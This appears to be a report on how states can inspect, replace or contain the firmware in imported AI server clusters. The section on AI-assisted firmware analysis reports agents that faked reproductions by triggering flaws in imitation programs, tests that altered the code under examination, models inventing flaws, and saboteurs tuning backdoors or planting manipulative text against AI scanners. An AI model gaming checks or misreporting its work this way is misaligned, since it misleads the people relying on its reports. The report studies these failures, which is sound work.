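A buyer who can't see the source code may be able to rely on a reviewer who has seen it. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, launched a scheme for such reviews with Microsoft and Google, called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Large cloud companies had been demanding separate security reviews of the same devices, and S.A.F.E. lets one review serve many customers.

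The device maker hires a security laboratory from an approved list and gives it the firmware, usually with the source code. The laboratory privately reports any flaws it finds, and the maker can fix them. The laboratory then signs a short report, which the Open Compute Project publishes. The report lists the product, the firmware version, the hash of the firmware image, the scope of the review and any known flaws that remain.

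An owner can compare the hash in a report with the update file or with a device's attested measurement, if the two cover the same data. The categories in the scheme's report format include processors, GPUs, network devices, storage and BMCs, so the scheme could in principle cover most of a server. Each report covers only one image, so a buyer has to look for the hash of every image. The DGX B300 would need at least 24 reports at first and roughly another dozen a year to keep up with its updates.

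The maker pays for the review and agrees its scope, and customers don't see the full findings. A laboratory that wants more work may hesitate to be harsh, although missing an obvious flaw in a public report would damage its reputation. The reviewers also spend limited time on each product. The British centre was still finding serious flaws in its tenth year.

### What each inspector received

The amount of access differed more between these cases than the political argument about them might suggest.

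| Inspector | What it received | What this could establish |
|---|---|---|
| British centre, for most products before 2020 | Source code and equipment | Flaws in the supplied code, without proof that networks ran it |
| British centre, for eight builds in 2020 | Source code linked to the images in use | Flaws in the code that networks ran |
| Chinese industry association, on Intel | Published flaws and product information | That Intel's products had flaws and remote-management functions |
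| Chinese regulator, on the H20 | A denial, plus any documents NVIDIA supplied privately | Nothing that outsiders can check |
| Buyer with a S.A.F.E. report | A laboratory's signed summary and the image's hash | That the laboratory reviewed this image within a stated scope |

Location checks don't belong in the table because they send information the other way, from the owner to the maker or the US government.

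A state without Britain's bargaining power might ask for something between the last row and the second. The maker could give its source code to a laboratory chosen by the state rather than to a foreign government. The laboratory could then build the image itself and confirm that it matched the release. The state would have to trust the laboratory's skill and honesty, but it would know that the reviewed code and the installed code were the same. The state would be wise to write this into the purchase contract, since the maker will have little reason to agree once it has delivered the servers.

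## Analysing closed firmware with AI

A state that cannot get the source code can still study the firmware images its devices run, as NVIDIA's researchers did with AMI's BMC software. This work used to need rare specialists, but AI models now do much of it at a price almost any government could afford. The models find many real flaws but miss many others, and people still have to check their findings.

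### From an image to a confirmed flaw

The inspector first needs a copy of the firmware, from the maker's update files or a flash chip. Neither source includes the start-up code fixed inside a chip, such as the code in a GPU's security processor. For the "Lights Out" project, Moore's team collected 61 gigabytes of firmware in 282 versions.

The inspector then unpacks the image. Moore's team extracted a complete Linux file system in 168 cases, using standard tools and no secret keys. Some images, including those for HPE's BMCs, contain no such file system, but an analyst can read their code directly. The team could not analyse older Huawei BMC images at all, because Huawei had encrypted them. The key is stored in a security chip on the server's board, so nobody can decrypt the file without the hardware.

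The unpacked programs are machine code. A disassembler lists the processor's instructions, which is fairly mechanical. A decompiler then tries to reconstruct something like the original source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original names are gone by then, so the output is full of meaningless labels. The tools can also fail without warning. When Moore's team processed HPE's iLO 4 firmware, 14 of 24 runs hit memory errors but still reported success.

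AI models read the decompiled code and suggest where flaws might be. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) found that models did poorly on raw machine code and better on decompiled code with sensible names and data types. For firmware, it also helped to have the model identify the open-source projects inside the image. The model could then look for flaws in their public source code and check whether the device had the same ones.

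The newest models need less help. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 new programs that no model could have seen in training and compiled them into 262 test cases. Removing the names from the compiled programs cut the scores of the four weakest models by at least half but did not change the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed every task in 82 percent of the cases where it gave a gradable result, at a cost of about $13.50 per case.

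Reading the code produces only a suspicion, which the analyst tests by running the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor and other hardware. Firmware often needs particular sensors or security chips and stops if the emulator doesn't imitate them. Moore's results varied a lot between products.

| BMC software | What Moore's team could run in an emulator |
|---|---|
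| OpenBMC | The complete system |
| Huawei openUBMC | The complete system, on a powerful computer |
| AMI MegaRAC | The complete system, for some builds |
| ATEN's software, used by Supermicro | Individual programs, with substitutes for missing hardware |
| HPE iLO 4, 5 and 6 | Nothing |

AI agents (models that can use software tools and work through many steps) have struggled to emulate firmware. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 known flaws in routers and similar devices. Given a flaw's CVE number, each model had three tries to find the firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. The models succeeded in only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw. In 45 percent of all runs, the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable program and triggered the flaw in that instead. An inspector who read only the agent's final report might think the agent had tested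 the real firmware.

None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026, and specialised tools may do better. *FirmCure* (2026) describes a group of agents that set up emulation for Linux-based firmware without the physical device. Most BMCs run Linux, so this approach could suit them.

The last step is a test on real hardware. Moore's team had nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors. Bajaj and colleagues describe an agent that reported that a device's firmware used blank encryption keys for Bluetooth, which would have been a serious flaw. Captured radio traffic then showed that the device never used that code. The agents could not do such tests alone, and one asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth analyser and recommended specific models. A state that owns a cluster at least has the right servers to test on.

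### What "Lights Out" cost

Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, Moore's team used 38 billion tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. Only 161 million of these were new output. Nearly all the rest was text the models repeatedly reread as they worked.

| Stage | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring exposed devices at scale | 18.8 | 50% |
| Materials and notes | 5.7 | 15% |
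| Reproducing flaws and emulation | 5.4 | 14% |
| Drafting advisories | 3.9 | 10% |
| Developing exploits | 2.3 | 6% |
| Unpacking and analysis | 1.9 | 5% |

38 billion tokens would cost $76,000 at $2 per million, the list price for new input to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Moore used other models, but the real bill was probably lower, because AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. A state inspecting its own servers would also not need the internet-wide measurements that took half the tokens.

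Finding possible flaws was the easy part. The team's audits produced 620 leads, and the team set aside 210 before triage, which means deciding which leads are real and important. Many of those 210 were default passwords or flaws that others had already published. A recount two days later listed 313 leads, 273 of them still blocked. The project ended with 123 confirmed findings. Moore warns that these counts were taken on different dates and can't be subtracted from one another, so 123 out of 620 is not a success rate. The team also kept 396 write-ups of experiments, which are labelled failures on one slide.

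For each lead, someone has to establish whether an intruder can reach the faulty code and whether another part of the program prevents the attack. Mistakes can go unnoticed until late in the process. Moore lists five leads that proved wrong, of which three had reached a draft advisory and two had reached a vendor.

Bajaj and colleagues had the same problem with models from the first half of 2026. Most of the flaws their agents suggested in Windows drivers did not exist. In about 25 web applications, the agents reported more than 200 flaws. A second round of AI checks halved the list, and the researchers had to check the rest themselves. A state that wants to inspect firmware would therefore run short of experienced engineers and test equipment long before it ran short of money for AI.

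#### Eight models on one module

Moore's team gave the same part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware to eight AI models and checked their answers line by line against the decompiled code. It tracked twelve issues. All eight models found six of them, but only one model found each of the two hardest. Some models exaggerated an issue, and some described a security check that the code did not contain.

Moore recommends running several models on the same file and counting how many agree, which helps filter out false leads. But an inspector who followed up only the findings most models shared would have missed both of the hardest issues. Inspectors can use agreement to decide what to check first, as long as someone eventually checks the rest.

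### How much does a scan miss?

Nobody knows how many flaws the 282 firmware versions contain, so "Lights Out" cannot show what share of them it found. In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues provided a better measure with MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents that audits open root-of-trust code, including Caliptra's.

MJOLNIR assigns an agent to each source file. Other agents merge duplicate reports of flaws and try to refute those that remain. Another agent then writes a test to trigger each flaw they can't refute, using the project's own test tools, and a final review rejects tests that altered the code they were supposed to examine. All the agents get a short description of what an attacker could control. In the main study of six codebases, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, although some bugs may be counted more than once because several runs found them.

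To measure what the system missed, the researchers tested it on an older version of Caliptra's firmware with 34 known security bugs. The maintainers had fixed them all after the models' training data ended.

| Kind of bug | Known | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough for a published CVE | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Other security bugs | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing extra protections | 7 | 0 | 0 |
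| Total | 34 | 10 | 17 |

With Flash, the auditing agents found 18 of the bugs, but the review stages wrongly dismissed eight of them, including one with a published CVE. With Argon, the review stages dismissed two of 19. Strict review saves human time but can discard real flaws, so an inspector should keep the rejected reports and check some of them.

#### A rough estimate for a planted flaw

Suppose a saboteur plants a flaw that looks like an ordinary bug, and a scan finds it at the same rate as Argon found the known bugs. One scan would then miss it about half the time. If each new scan had an independent chance of finding it, the probability that n scans all miss it would be

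(1/2)ⁿ

If each scan had an independent 50 percent chance of finding a given flaw, five scans would miss it about 3 percent of the time. But if the model always found the same half of the flaws, five scans would be no better than one.

MacDonald and colleagues ran MJOLNIR five times with Flash on another part of Caliptra's firmware, and the runs reported 25 distinct issues in total. Sixteen appeared in only one run and just three in all five, so repeating a scan helps catch issues that a single run misses.

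However, different models tend to miss the same things. If Flash and Argon had missed known bugs independently, together they should have found about 22 of the 34. They found 17, because Argon found every bug that Flash did. Many of the bugs both missed involved rules from outside standards, or hardware settings that had to survive a restart. An agent that sees only the code may be unable to detect that something is missing.

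Repeated scans also give people more to check. In a separate test by Spence and colleagues, without safety restrictions or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent of cases on one try and 99 percent within four. The researchers had an automatic grader to identify the right answer, but a firmware inspector would have to work out which of four conflicting answers to believe.

The figure of one half could be too pessimistic for some backdoors. Argon found all five bugs with published CVEs, and a backdoor that gave full control of a device might resemble those five more than the minor bugs. But five bugs are too few to rely on, and MJOLNIR had source code, design documents and working tests, which an inspector of closed firmware normally lacks.

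### Why a deliberate backdoor may be harder to find

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, a saboteur tries to hide the flaw. The saboteur can run the same AI models on the malicious code before releasing it and revise it until they stop reporting it. The saboteur can also spread the backdoor over several files, each harmless by itself. Each of MJOLNIR's auditing agents starts from one file and has to find related code itself. MJOLNIR also assumes that the code contains no text meant to manipulate the AI, which would be risky to assume of a supplier that the state distrusts.

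The best direct evidence on planted backdoors dates from February 2026 and is already old. Grabowski and colleagues hid fairly simple backdoors in compiled versions of open-source network programs, and the best model found 49 percent of them. On clean programs, models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28 percent of the time. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 located the malicious function and noted that it ran commands, but classified this as normal behaviour for the program without checking the source of the commands, which was the network.

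Most models did worse when the backdoor was disguised. Quesma, the company behind the benchmark, reports that one model found a partly concealed backdoor 67 percent of the time and that ten models never found it. The percentages suggest that each model had only about three tries. False alarms are less of a problem for some models. According to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, one version of GPT-5.2 found 46 percent of the backdoors without a false alarm. Quesma's list includes no model from the second half of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results in Spence's tests suggest that newer models would do much better. None of these tests involved a saboteur who could adapt the backdoor to the inspector's tools.

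### GPU and adapter firmware

Most of this work has focused on BMCs. Moore's study included NVIDIA's BlueField-3, but there seems to be no published AI analysis of the firmware in a current data-centre GPU or a ConnectX adapter. This is a large gap because those devices handle the training run itself.

GSP-RM, the program that manages an NVIDIA GPU, would be a reasonable place to start because the GPU's owner already has the file. But it is tens of megabytes long, while Spence's test programs averaged about 17,000 lines of source code. Only three of those programs were firmware, and they were compiled into six test cases.

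Testing a suspicion would be harder still. An emulator would have to imitate the GPU's internal hardware, which NVIDIA has documented only in part. Inspectors could use a real GPU, but it would reject firmware they had modified to record its own activity, because the modified version would lack NVIDIA's signature. They could still send commands to the GPU and watch the results, which may be enough to confirm a crash but would rarely reveal a function that waits for a secret trigger.

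### Proving that code is correct

In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do, and software checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. For example, a proof might establish that no message, whatever its length, can make the program write beyond the memory set aside for that message. This would rule out the kind of memory error that NVIDIA found in AMI's login code. A scan can miss such errors, so a clean result doesn't prove there are none.

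Formal verification is practical for small, important pieces of firmware. MacDonald and colleagues cite *DICE⋆* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021), a formally verified implementation of the DICE attestation scheme. Since about 2018, NVIDIA has written some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs. Buyers cannot check those proofs for a GPU because they would need the source code.

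A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A program proved free of memory errors could still contain a secret password. In Supermicro's faulty signature check, the BMC correctly hashed the regions listed in the image's map, so a proof of that step would have succeeded. To expose the fault, the specification would also have needed to require Supermicro's signature on the map.

Proofs about source code also usually assume that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and the owner still has to show that the device runs the verified code. But verification could complement AI scans well. Several of the bugs that MJOLNIR missed broke rules in outside standards. If engineers had written those rules into a specification, the proof could not have succeeded until they dealt with those bugs.

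### The same tools for inspectors and intruders

AI makes firmware inspection feasible for many more states. A MJOLNIR run on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost about $31 with Argon. At that price, scanning 24 images five times each would cost about $3,700. Closed firmware would cost more to scan, perhaps many times more, but the AI cost would still be tiny compared with the price of a cluster. A team smaller than Britain's Huawei centre could now do a useful first review, although it would still need people who could judge the results.

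Access to the best models may be a bigger obstacle than price. The public version of GPT-6 Astra often refused Spence's tasks on safety grounds and produced no gradable result for any of the six firmware cases. The unrestricted versions that did best were not available to customers. A state worried about depending on American hardware might have to ask an American AI company for special access to inspect it. Models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, Chinese companies that usually let others download and run their models, did far worse in the same tests, with DeepSeek's fully solving two of the 262 cases and Z.ai's none. MJOLNIR can use models that run on the inspector's own computers, which at least keeps sensitive code from being sent to a foreign company.

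Intruders can download the same firmware images and use the same methods as inspectors. They need only one exploitable flaw, while an inspector wants to find them all. They can test a suspected flaw on any server they can buy, and they don't have to write advisories or wait for a vendor to reply. A government that finds a flaw may keep it secret for its own intelligence service to use, which leaves its own servers exposed to anyone else who finds it.

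Makers probably have the most to gain, because they have the source code and can fix bugs before release. Three root-of-trust projects already run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 in four months. An owner who finds a flaw in a released image still depends on the maker for a fix. Until then, the owner can only restrict access to the device, turn off the affected feature if possible, or stop using the device.

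## Replacing the firmware

An owner who could install different firmware would no longer depend on the maker for fixes, or have to trust a maker suspected of planting a flaw. Replacing the firmware requires documents that describe the hardware, code that works on it, and a device that accepts firmware signed by the owner. A determined state can get all three for a BMC, but for the GPUs and network adapters in today's AI clusters, it would need the maker's help with all three.

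### How a chip can change owners

A server usually arrives with its maker's keys installed. IBM's *Ownership and control of firmware in Open Compute Project devices* explains that this set-up determines whether anyone else can later take control of the firmware, either in person at the machine or through an authenticated remote command. Whoever holds the top key usually uses it to sign other keys, not the firmware itself. A maker could therefore sign a state's key for the servers that state buys without handing over the maker's own key.

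OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip that Google designed with partners, lets the owner do more. A draft OpenTitan protocol describes how one owner can pass the chip to another "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". A transfer has four main steps.

1. The current owner signs a command that unlocks the chip. The command contains a random number from the chip, so nobody can record it and reuse it later. The owner can open the chip to anyone or only to the holder of a particular key.
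2. The new owner writes their public keys and settings into a spare storage area on the chip.
3. The new owner signs their firmware and puts it in the unused half of the chip's flash memory. The chip tries to start it, and goes back to the old firmware if the signature is wrong.
4. Once the new firmware works, the new owner signs a command that makes the change permanent. The chip then locks itself to the new keys.

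A state that buys equipment with such a chip would do well to have the seller unlock it only for the state's key. If the seller unlocks it for any key, someone who intercepts the shipment could claim the chip first. The state would probably notice, because the chip would reject its keys, but it would then have a server it could not use.

In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip creates a new secret during the transfer, so its later attestation reports carry the new owner's identity. The chip's maker cannot unlock a chip that its owner has locked, so the owner has to look after the keys. The draft protocol suggests keeping the most important key offline and requiring several people to approve its use.

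The chip's maker still controls the lowest layers. It builds in the first start-up code and signs the next program to run, which carries out the transfer. It can also turn off transfers at the factory, so a buyer cannot assume that every product with an OpenTitan chip allows them.

The OpenTitan chip was on sale in Chromebook laptops by March 2026, after about seven years of work, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Nuvoton makes the chip, and Google expected to start using it in its own data centres later that year. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests of the physical chip by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. Few closed roots of trust have undergone such tests in public.

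Caliptra may eventually offer something similar. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lists ownership transfer among the features that vendors require. Ownership transfer is a design goal, and a chip maker could still build Caliptra into a GPU that runs only the maker's firmware.

### From a hackathon to AI servers

OpenBMC began because Facebook, a large buyer, did not want to keep waiting for its supplier. In 2014 Facebook was developing a network switch called Wedge, and a partner was writing the BMC software. According to Facebook's *Birth of "OpenBMC"*, new requirements kept delaying the work, so four engineers used a company hackathon to write their own. Within 24 hours they had a basic image that could switch on the host, change the fan speed and accept remote logins. Eight months later, Facebook was using a finished version in production.

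Dropbox's *RunBMC OCP hardware spec solves data center BMC pain points* reports that the engineers built on a chip vendor's development package after finding many bugs and unnecessary features in the existing software. About a year after publishing the code, Facebook announced that OpenBMC would cover all the hardware in its data centres.

IBM and Rackspace started another project in 2015, also called OpenBMC, and the two projects eventually merged, according to jessfraz's *Opening up the baseboard management controller*. In March 2018 IBM gave its code to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In *OpenBMC Project Community Comes Together at The Linux Foundation*, Zemlin (2018) named Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft as supporters. Cloud companies wanted to find and fix faults faster than their suppliers did, and to apply their own security rules.

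OpenBMC has since spread to ordinary server makers and to NVIDIA, which has contributed a description of one of its GB200 boards to the public project. A state that wanted its own BMC software for NVIDIA servers could start from that code, but it would also inherit OpenBMC's flaws.

### Moving OpenBMC to a new board

Facebook divided its BMC code into three layers: programs that any BMC can use, code for a particular BMC chip, and code for a particular board. If a state's servers use a common ASPEED chip, most of the work of replacing the firmware is in the board layer. Moore's team found that six released firmware images from four vendors all started on one emulated AST2600, which suggests that the differences between products are mainly outside the chip layer.

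The OpenBMC project no longer officially supports its guide to adding a new system, but keeps it online as a useful reference. An engineer copies the files for a similar board, changes the names and builds an image. The first build takes hours, but the slow part is describing the new board. The firmware needs to specify which pin switches on the power, where each temperature sensor is and how each fan behaves. The engineer gets much of this from the board's circuit diagram.

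The guide's example is a server called Romulus, whose BMC sets each fan with a number from 0 to 255. The software calculates the speed it should then measure as

speed = 21 × setting + 1,600

At the top setting of 255, the fan should report 6,955. If the reading is more than 15 percent off for over 30 seconds, the BMC marks the fan as broken. Another table sets the minimum fan speed at each temperature. An engineer who guessed these values on an AI server could overheat it.

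Four people started OpenBMC, so a port does not need a large organisation. With the circuit diagrams and a few test servers, a team of five to ten experienced engineers could probably produce a usable version within a year. Without the diagrams, they would have to trace the board's wiring and observe the original firmware running, which might double the time. These figures are estimates, since companies rarely publish how many people a port takes or how long.

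#### What stays closed

Even a BMC that runs OpenBMC contains some code its owner cannot read. ASPEED supplies ready-made binary files for its newest chip, the AST2700, and describes them as essential for setting up the hardware, starting the system and providing security features based on Caliptra. In a driver that an ASPEED engineer proposed in May 2026 (Chen, *ram*), the start-up program uses such a file to load firmware for the circuit that connects the chip to its memory.

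The GPU tray's separate BMC is a bigger gap. A state might replace the software on the motherboard's BMC and still depend on NVIDIA's software for the one that manages the GPUs.

#### Getting the board to accept it

The BMC must also accept the new image. On many ASPEED-based boards, whether it does depends on fuses in the chip. If the server maker has burned in its own key, the owner needs the maker's cooperation. If the fuses are blank, the owner can burn in their own key. HPE has offered a transfer process on some ProLiant servers that lets customers run OpenBMC under their own keys. NVIDIA's servers have separate root-of-trust chips, and an owner should assume that these reject any BMC image without NVIDIA's signature unless NVIDIA agrees otherwise.

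A state therefore has to negotiate whose key goes into the servers' fuses before it places the order, because nobody can change the key once 12,500 servers have arrived with the maker's.

Installing the new software on a whole cluster is fairly quick, since a program can send it to every BMC at once. But a BMC that fails to start afterwards needs a technician. If this happened on 1 percent of 12,500 nodes and each repair took two hours, technicians would need 250 hours in total. Maintaining the software is a larger commitment than installing it. The state would no longer have to wait for a server maker to pass on OpenBMC's fixes, but its own engineers would have to test and install every fix for as long as the cluster ran.

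Replacing the BMC's chip as well as its software would take longer. *Platform Porting*, by michaeltien8901, lists only ASPEED and Nuvoton chips as supported by OpenBMC. The OpenPOWER Foundation has promoted LibreBMC, a BMC with an open processor design on a standard plug-in card. It would suit a state that distrusts both ASPEED and Nuvoton, but there seems to be no public evidence that any large data centre uses it.

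### Servers without a conventional BMC

Some companies have changed the hardware itself. Oxide, an American company that began shipping complete server racks in 2023, uses a small microcontroller called a service processor in place of a BMC. It can switch the host on and off, read sensors and relay the host's text console. It has no remote screen and does not run Linux. Oxide wrote the service processor's operating system, Hubris, and published the source code in 2021. Because the service processor has fewer functions than a BMC, an inspector has much less code to read.

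Oxide also did without a conventional BIOS. Its own code starts the AMD processors, but only after AMD's closed firmware has run in a security processor and set up the memory. Coreboot, an open-source alternative to the BIOS, also relies on closed code from Intel when it runs on Intel servers. Oxide found flaws in the fixed start-up code of the NXP chip it had chosen as its root of trust. It could report them to NXP but could not correct the code in chips it had already bought.

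Oxide designed its racks for general computing, so they are not a ready substitute for a DGX B300. But they show that a small company can replace most of a server's management firmware in about four years if it also designs the server.

Amazon's Nitro system, announced in 2017, moves networking, storage and management onto cards with chips that Amazon designed. A separate security chip controls writes to the motherboard's firmware. According to Amazon, the server still has a BMC, but the security chip can block the BMC's fast connection to the host's processor. Amazon also uses Nitro in servers with NVIDIA GPUs, so this approach works for AI.

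Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes a root-of-trust chip that Google designed and puts in its servers and network equipment. Amazon and Google both buy enough servers to justify designing chips for them. A state that wants 12,500 nodes probably would not buy enough, and it cannot buy Nitro cards for its own servers because Amazon keeps them for its cloud and for equipment it manages on customers' premises.

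### National programmes

#### China

China has gone further than any other state outside the United States, with its own BMC chips and software. Kunpeng's *TaiShan BMC Software* describes the Hi1711, a management chip that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, developed for servers based on Huawei's Kunpeng processors.

Huawei also started openUBMC, an open-source BMC project separate from OpenBMC. openUBMC (2025) reported that one of Huawei's partners presented a commercial deployment on Kunpeng servers and servers with Ascend accelerators at a conference in Beijing in May 2025. In July 2025, openUBMC said that its members had delivered nearly 20 commercial versions to customers in cloud services, finance and public utilities. That is good evidence of real use, but the number of versions doesn't measure how many servers run them.

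openUBMC counted contributions from 17 organisations and 565,000 new lines of code in its September 2025 release. The March 2026 release added support for another chip, the 1712, and for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 adapter (openUBMC 2026). By June the software could also manage several NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100. China can thus use its own BMC software in a server that still depends on American GPUs.

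Domestic BMC software can have the same kinds of flaws as Supermicro's or AMI's. The notes for openUBMC's June release list fixes for 22 published vulnerabilities, all in general open-source packages that it shares with projects worldwide. Fifteen were in a single web library, Axios. The release also corrected a mistake in openUBMC's own signing process, which had left out the program that starts the BMC's operating system.

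Other Chinese companies have their own chips. Loongson's *LS2K0500* describes a processor for uses ranging from printers to BMCs. In December 2024, Zhou proposed Linux drivers for this BMC in *LoongArch* and wrote that servers similar to Loongson's 3C6000 had it. The drivers let the host use the BMC's display and IPMI connection. They are evidence that the hardware exists, but they don't show how many customers have it.

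Alibaba Cloud designed a BMC chip called the CMU610, with two processor cores, built-in memory and a root of trust. The company's engineers moved OpenBMC from Linux to a smaller operating system and say they kept more than 90 percent of the code. These details come from a republished summary that does not include the number of servers using the chip.

BMC chips do not need the most advanced factories, so China can make them much more easily than GPUs. Many Chinese servers probably still contain ASPEED chips, given the company's share of the world market. H3C builds on OpenBMC.

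#### Russia and India

Russia's best-documented effort relies on foreign chips. YADRO, a Russian server maker, adapted OpenBMC for its Vegman servers and published much of the work. In 2021 its engineers submitted descriptions of three Vegman boards to the Linux project, all of which use ASPEED's AST2500 chip. Russian engineers can read, change and build this software themselves, and its open licence lets them keep using the existing code under sanctions. The licence does not secure their supply of the Taiwanese chips.

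India's programme has focused on whole servers. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government research organisation, designed a server called Rudra, and the prime minister inaugurated three supercomputers based on it in September 2024. The servers use Intel processors, and some nodes have NVIDIA GPUs. Because India controls the board design, it has the circuit diagrams needed to port BMC software to the server. It is unclear from the public announcements who wrote Rudra's BMC software or who holds its signing keys.

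Neither country has shown that it can replace the firmware in the components that do the AI work.

### Network adapters

Independent programmers have replaced the firmware of at least one network adapter, Broadcom's BCM5719. Raptor Computing Systems put the adapter in its Talos II board, which was meant for customers who wanted no closed firmware in their computers. Hugo Landau studied the original firmware and wrote a description of how the hardware worked. Evan Lojewski then wrote new firmware from that description, so that nobody could accuse him of copying Broadcom's code. The work lasted from about 2018 to 2020.

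The BCM5719 was a favourable case. It has four 1 Gbit/s ports and small processors of well-known types. Most importantly, it did not check firmware signatures, so it would run whatever the programmers wrote.

A ConnectX-8 is about 200 times as fast and has to manage congestion among thousands of other adapters. NVIDIA has not published the documents a programmer would need. A larger team might still write replacement firmware in several years, but the cluster would be close to retirement by then. The adapter would also reject the firmware because it lacked NVIDIA's signature.

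Replacing the adapter is more realistic than replacing its firmware. Amazon connects its GPU servers with adapters based on Nitro, and Huawei uses its own links between Ascend accelerators. Smaller Chinese companies also make adapters, and openUBMC's June release added support for one that runs at 25 gigabits a second. That is fast enough for a management or storage network but about one thirtieth the speed of a ConnectX-8. An importer that switched to another company's adapter would have a choice of supplier, but the new firmware would usually also be closed and signed by the company that supplied it.

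### GPUs and their alternatives

No documented method lets an owner install their own firmware on a current NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The start-up sequence described in the Linux kernel documentation for Hopper and Blackwell has no step where an owner could add a key, and NVIDIA does not appear to offer a way to do so privately. Hackers unlocked the CMP 170HX, but it uses an older chip. A similar flaw in Blackwell would be a poor basis for a national cluster, as are the flaws in Supermicro's signature check.

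A state that doesn't trust NVIDIA's firmware therefore needs a different accelerator, and must consider who controls the firmware on that one. If the Chinese government uses Huawei's Ascend, the signing key is held by a Chinese company that it can inspect and pressure, instead of an American one. This gives the government more control, whatever the quality of the code, but a third country would not have the same power over Huawei.

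Tenstorrent, a North American chip company, has published much of the source code for the firmware that manages its Blackhole accelerators. Buyers can read and build that code, which NVIDIA's customers cannot do with NVIDIA's firmware. A state that switched to Blackhole would have to move its AI software to a less widely used chip and accept lower performance per chip. This might be a reasonable trade-off for a project where sabotage is the main concern, but few states have considered firmware a good enough reason to give up NVIDIA's speed.

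The last option is for the state to design its own accelerator, as Google and Amazon have done. Its engineers would write most of the firmware and hold the keys. They would probably still license some circuits from other companies, including the memory interface, and these can come with closed firmware, as the AST2700's memory interface does. A factory in Taiwan or South Korea would very likely make the chips. A first design would take perhaps five years and cost far more than a programme to inspect NVIDIA's firmware images.

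### Which states could replace which layer

Two of the questions about each layer, who can read its source code and who holds its signing key, have mostly documented answers.

| Layer | Who can read the source | Who normally holds the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Anyone, for OpenBMC and openUBMC; otherwise the software's maker and its licensees | The server maker |
| BIOS | The BIOS supplier and the server makers that license it | The server maker |
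| Linux system on a BlueField-3 card | The owner, if they build it from source | The owner, who can add keys |
| ConnectX-8 firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Ascend firmware | Huawei | Probably Huawei (judgement) |

The United States and China are each better placed than a foreign state to get source code or signatures from their own companies. An "ally with bargaining power" is a state whose order is large enough that a server maker would accept special terms, though perhaps not large enough that NVIDIA would.

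Every entry in the next table is my judgement. The times run from the decision to replace a layer to the first working cluster, and I assume a competent, well-funded team.

| Layer | United States | China | Ally with bargaining power | Importer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Under a year; its cloud companies already do this | Already done on some Chinese servers; about a year on imported boards that accept its key | One to two years, if the contract includes keys and circuit diagrams | Two years or more, and only on boards that accept its key |
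| BIOS | One to two years with the processor maker's help | Already possible on Chinese processors; doubtful on new American ones | Two years or more with the processor maker's help | Unlikely |
| Linux system on a BlueField-3 card | Months | Months, if it can buy the cards | Months | Months, with some hired expertise |
| Network adapter firmware | One to two years if NVIDIA cooperates; Amazon already uses its own adapters | Only by changing the adapter; several years to match NVIDIA's speed | Only if NVIDIA agrees to sign it | No |
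| GPU firmware | Two years or more, and only if NVIDIA cooperates | Only by using Chinese accelerators, as some clusters already do | No; about five years to design another chip | No; it can only change supplier |

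## Running a cluster on firmware that cannot be verified

A state that can neither inspect nor replace the firmware in its GPUs and network adapters can still limit the harm that firmware could do. Which limits are worth imposing depends on the threat.

An intruder may exploit an accidental flaw, as someone did with AMI's BMC software in 2025, but needs a route into the cluster to do so. A maker, or a government with power over it, may sign a malicious update, which does nothing until someone installs it. Servers may also arrive with an implant, either in the official firmware or added by someone who opened the crates on the way, and that implant is already there when the owner first switches the server on.

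### Closing the routes to the BMCs

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint advice on protecting BMCs in June 2023. CISA (2023) warned that owners often overlook passwords, firmware updates and network separation. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the agencies advise owners to change factory passwords, give BMCs their own network, restrict which computers can contact them, and limit or block their internet access. They also recommend checking for updates every month or quarter, and regularly copying the firmware to check for unexpected changes. The agencies consider anti-malware programs and TPM attestation ineffective against a compromised BMC.

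The agencies suggest isolating the BMC network with a VLAN, which separates traffic through settings in shared switches. A state could instead buy separate switches and cables. Connecting one BMC port on each of 12,500 nodes would take 261 switches with 48 ports each, which would cost little compared with the GPUs. Those switches also run closed firmware, so it would be sensible to buy them from a company that did not supply the servers.

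*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable foreign intelligence services. It is a draft by a non-profit task force and has no official status. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It prohibits any connection between the cluster's network and outside networks, and it requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. At one megabit a second, for example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months.

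This kind of isolation slows everyone down. Engineers have to work on site or in a guarded office on the same network, and someone has to carry in and check every software package, firmware update and attestation reference value.

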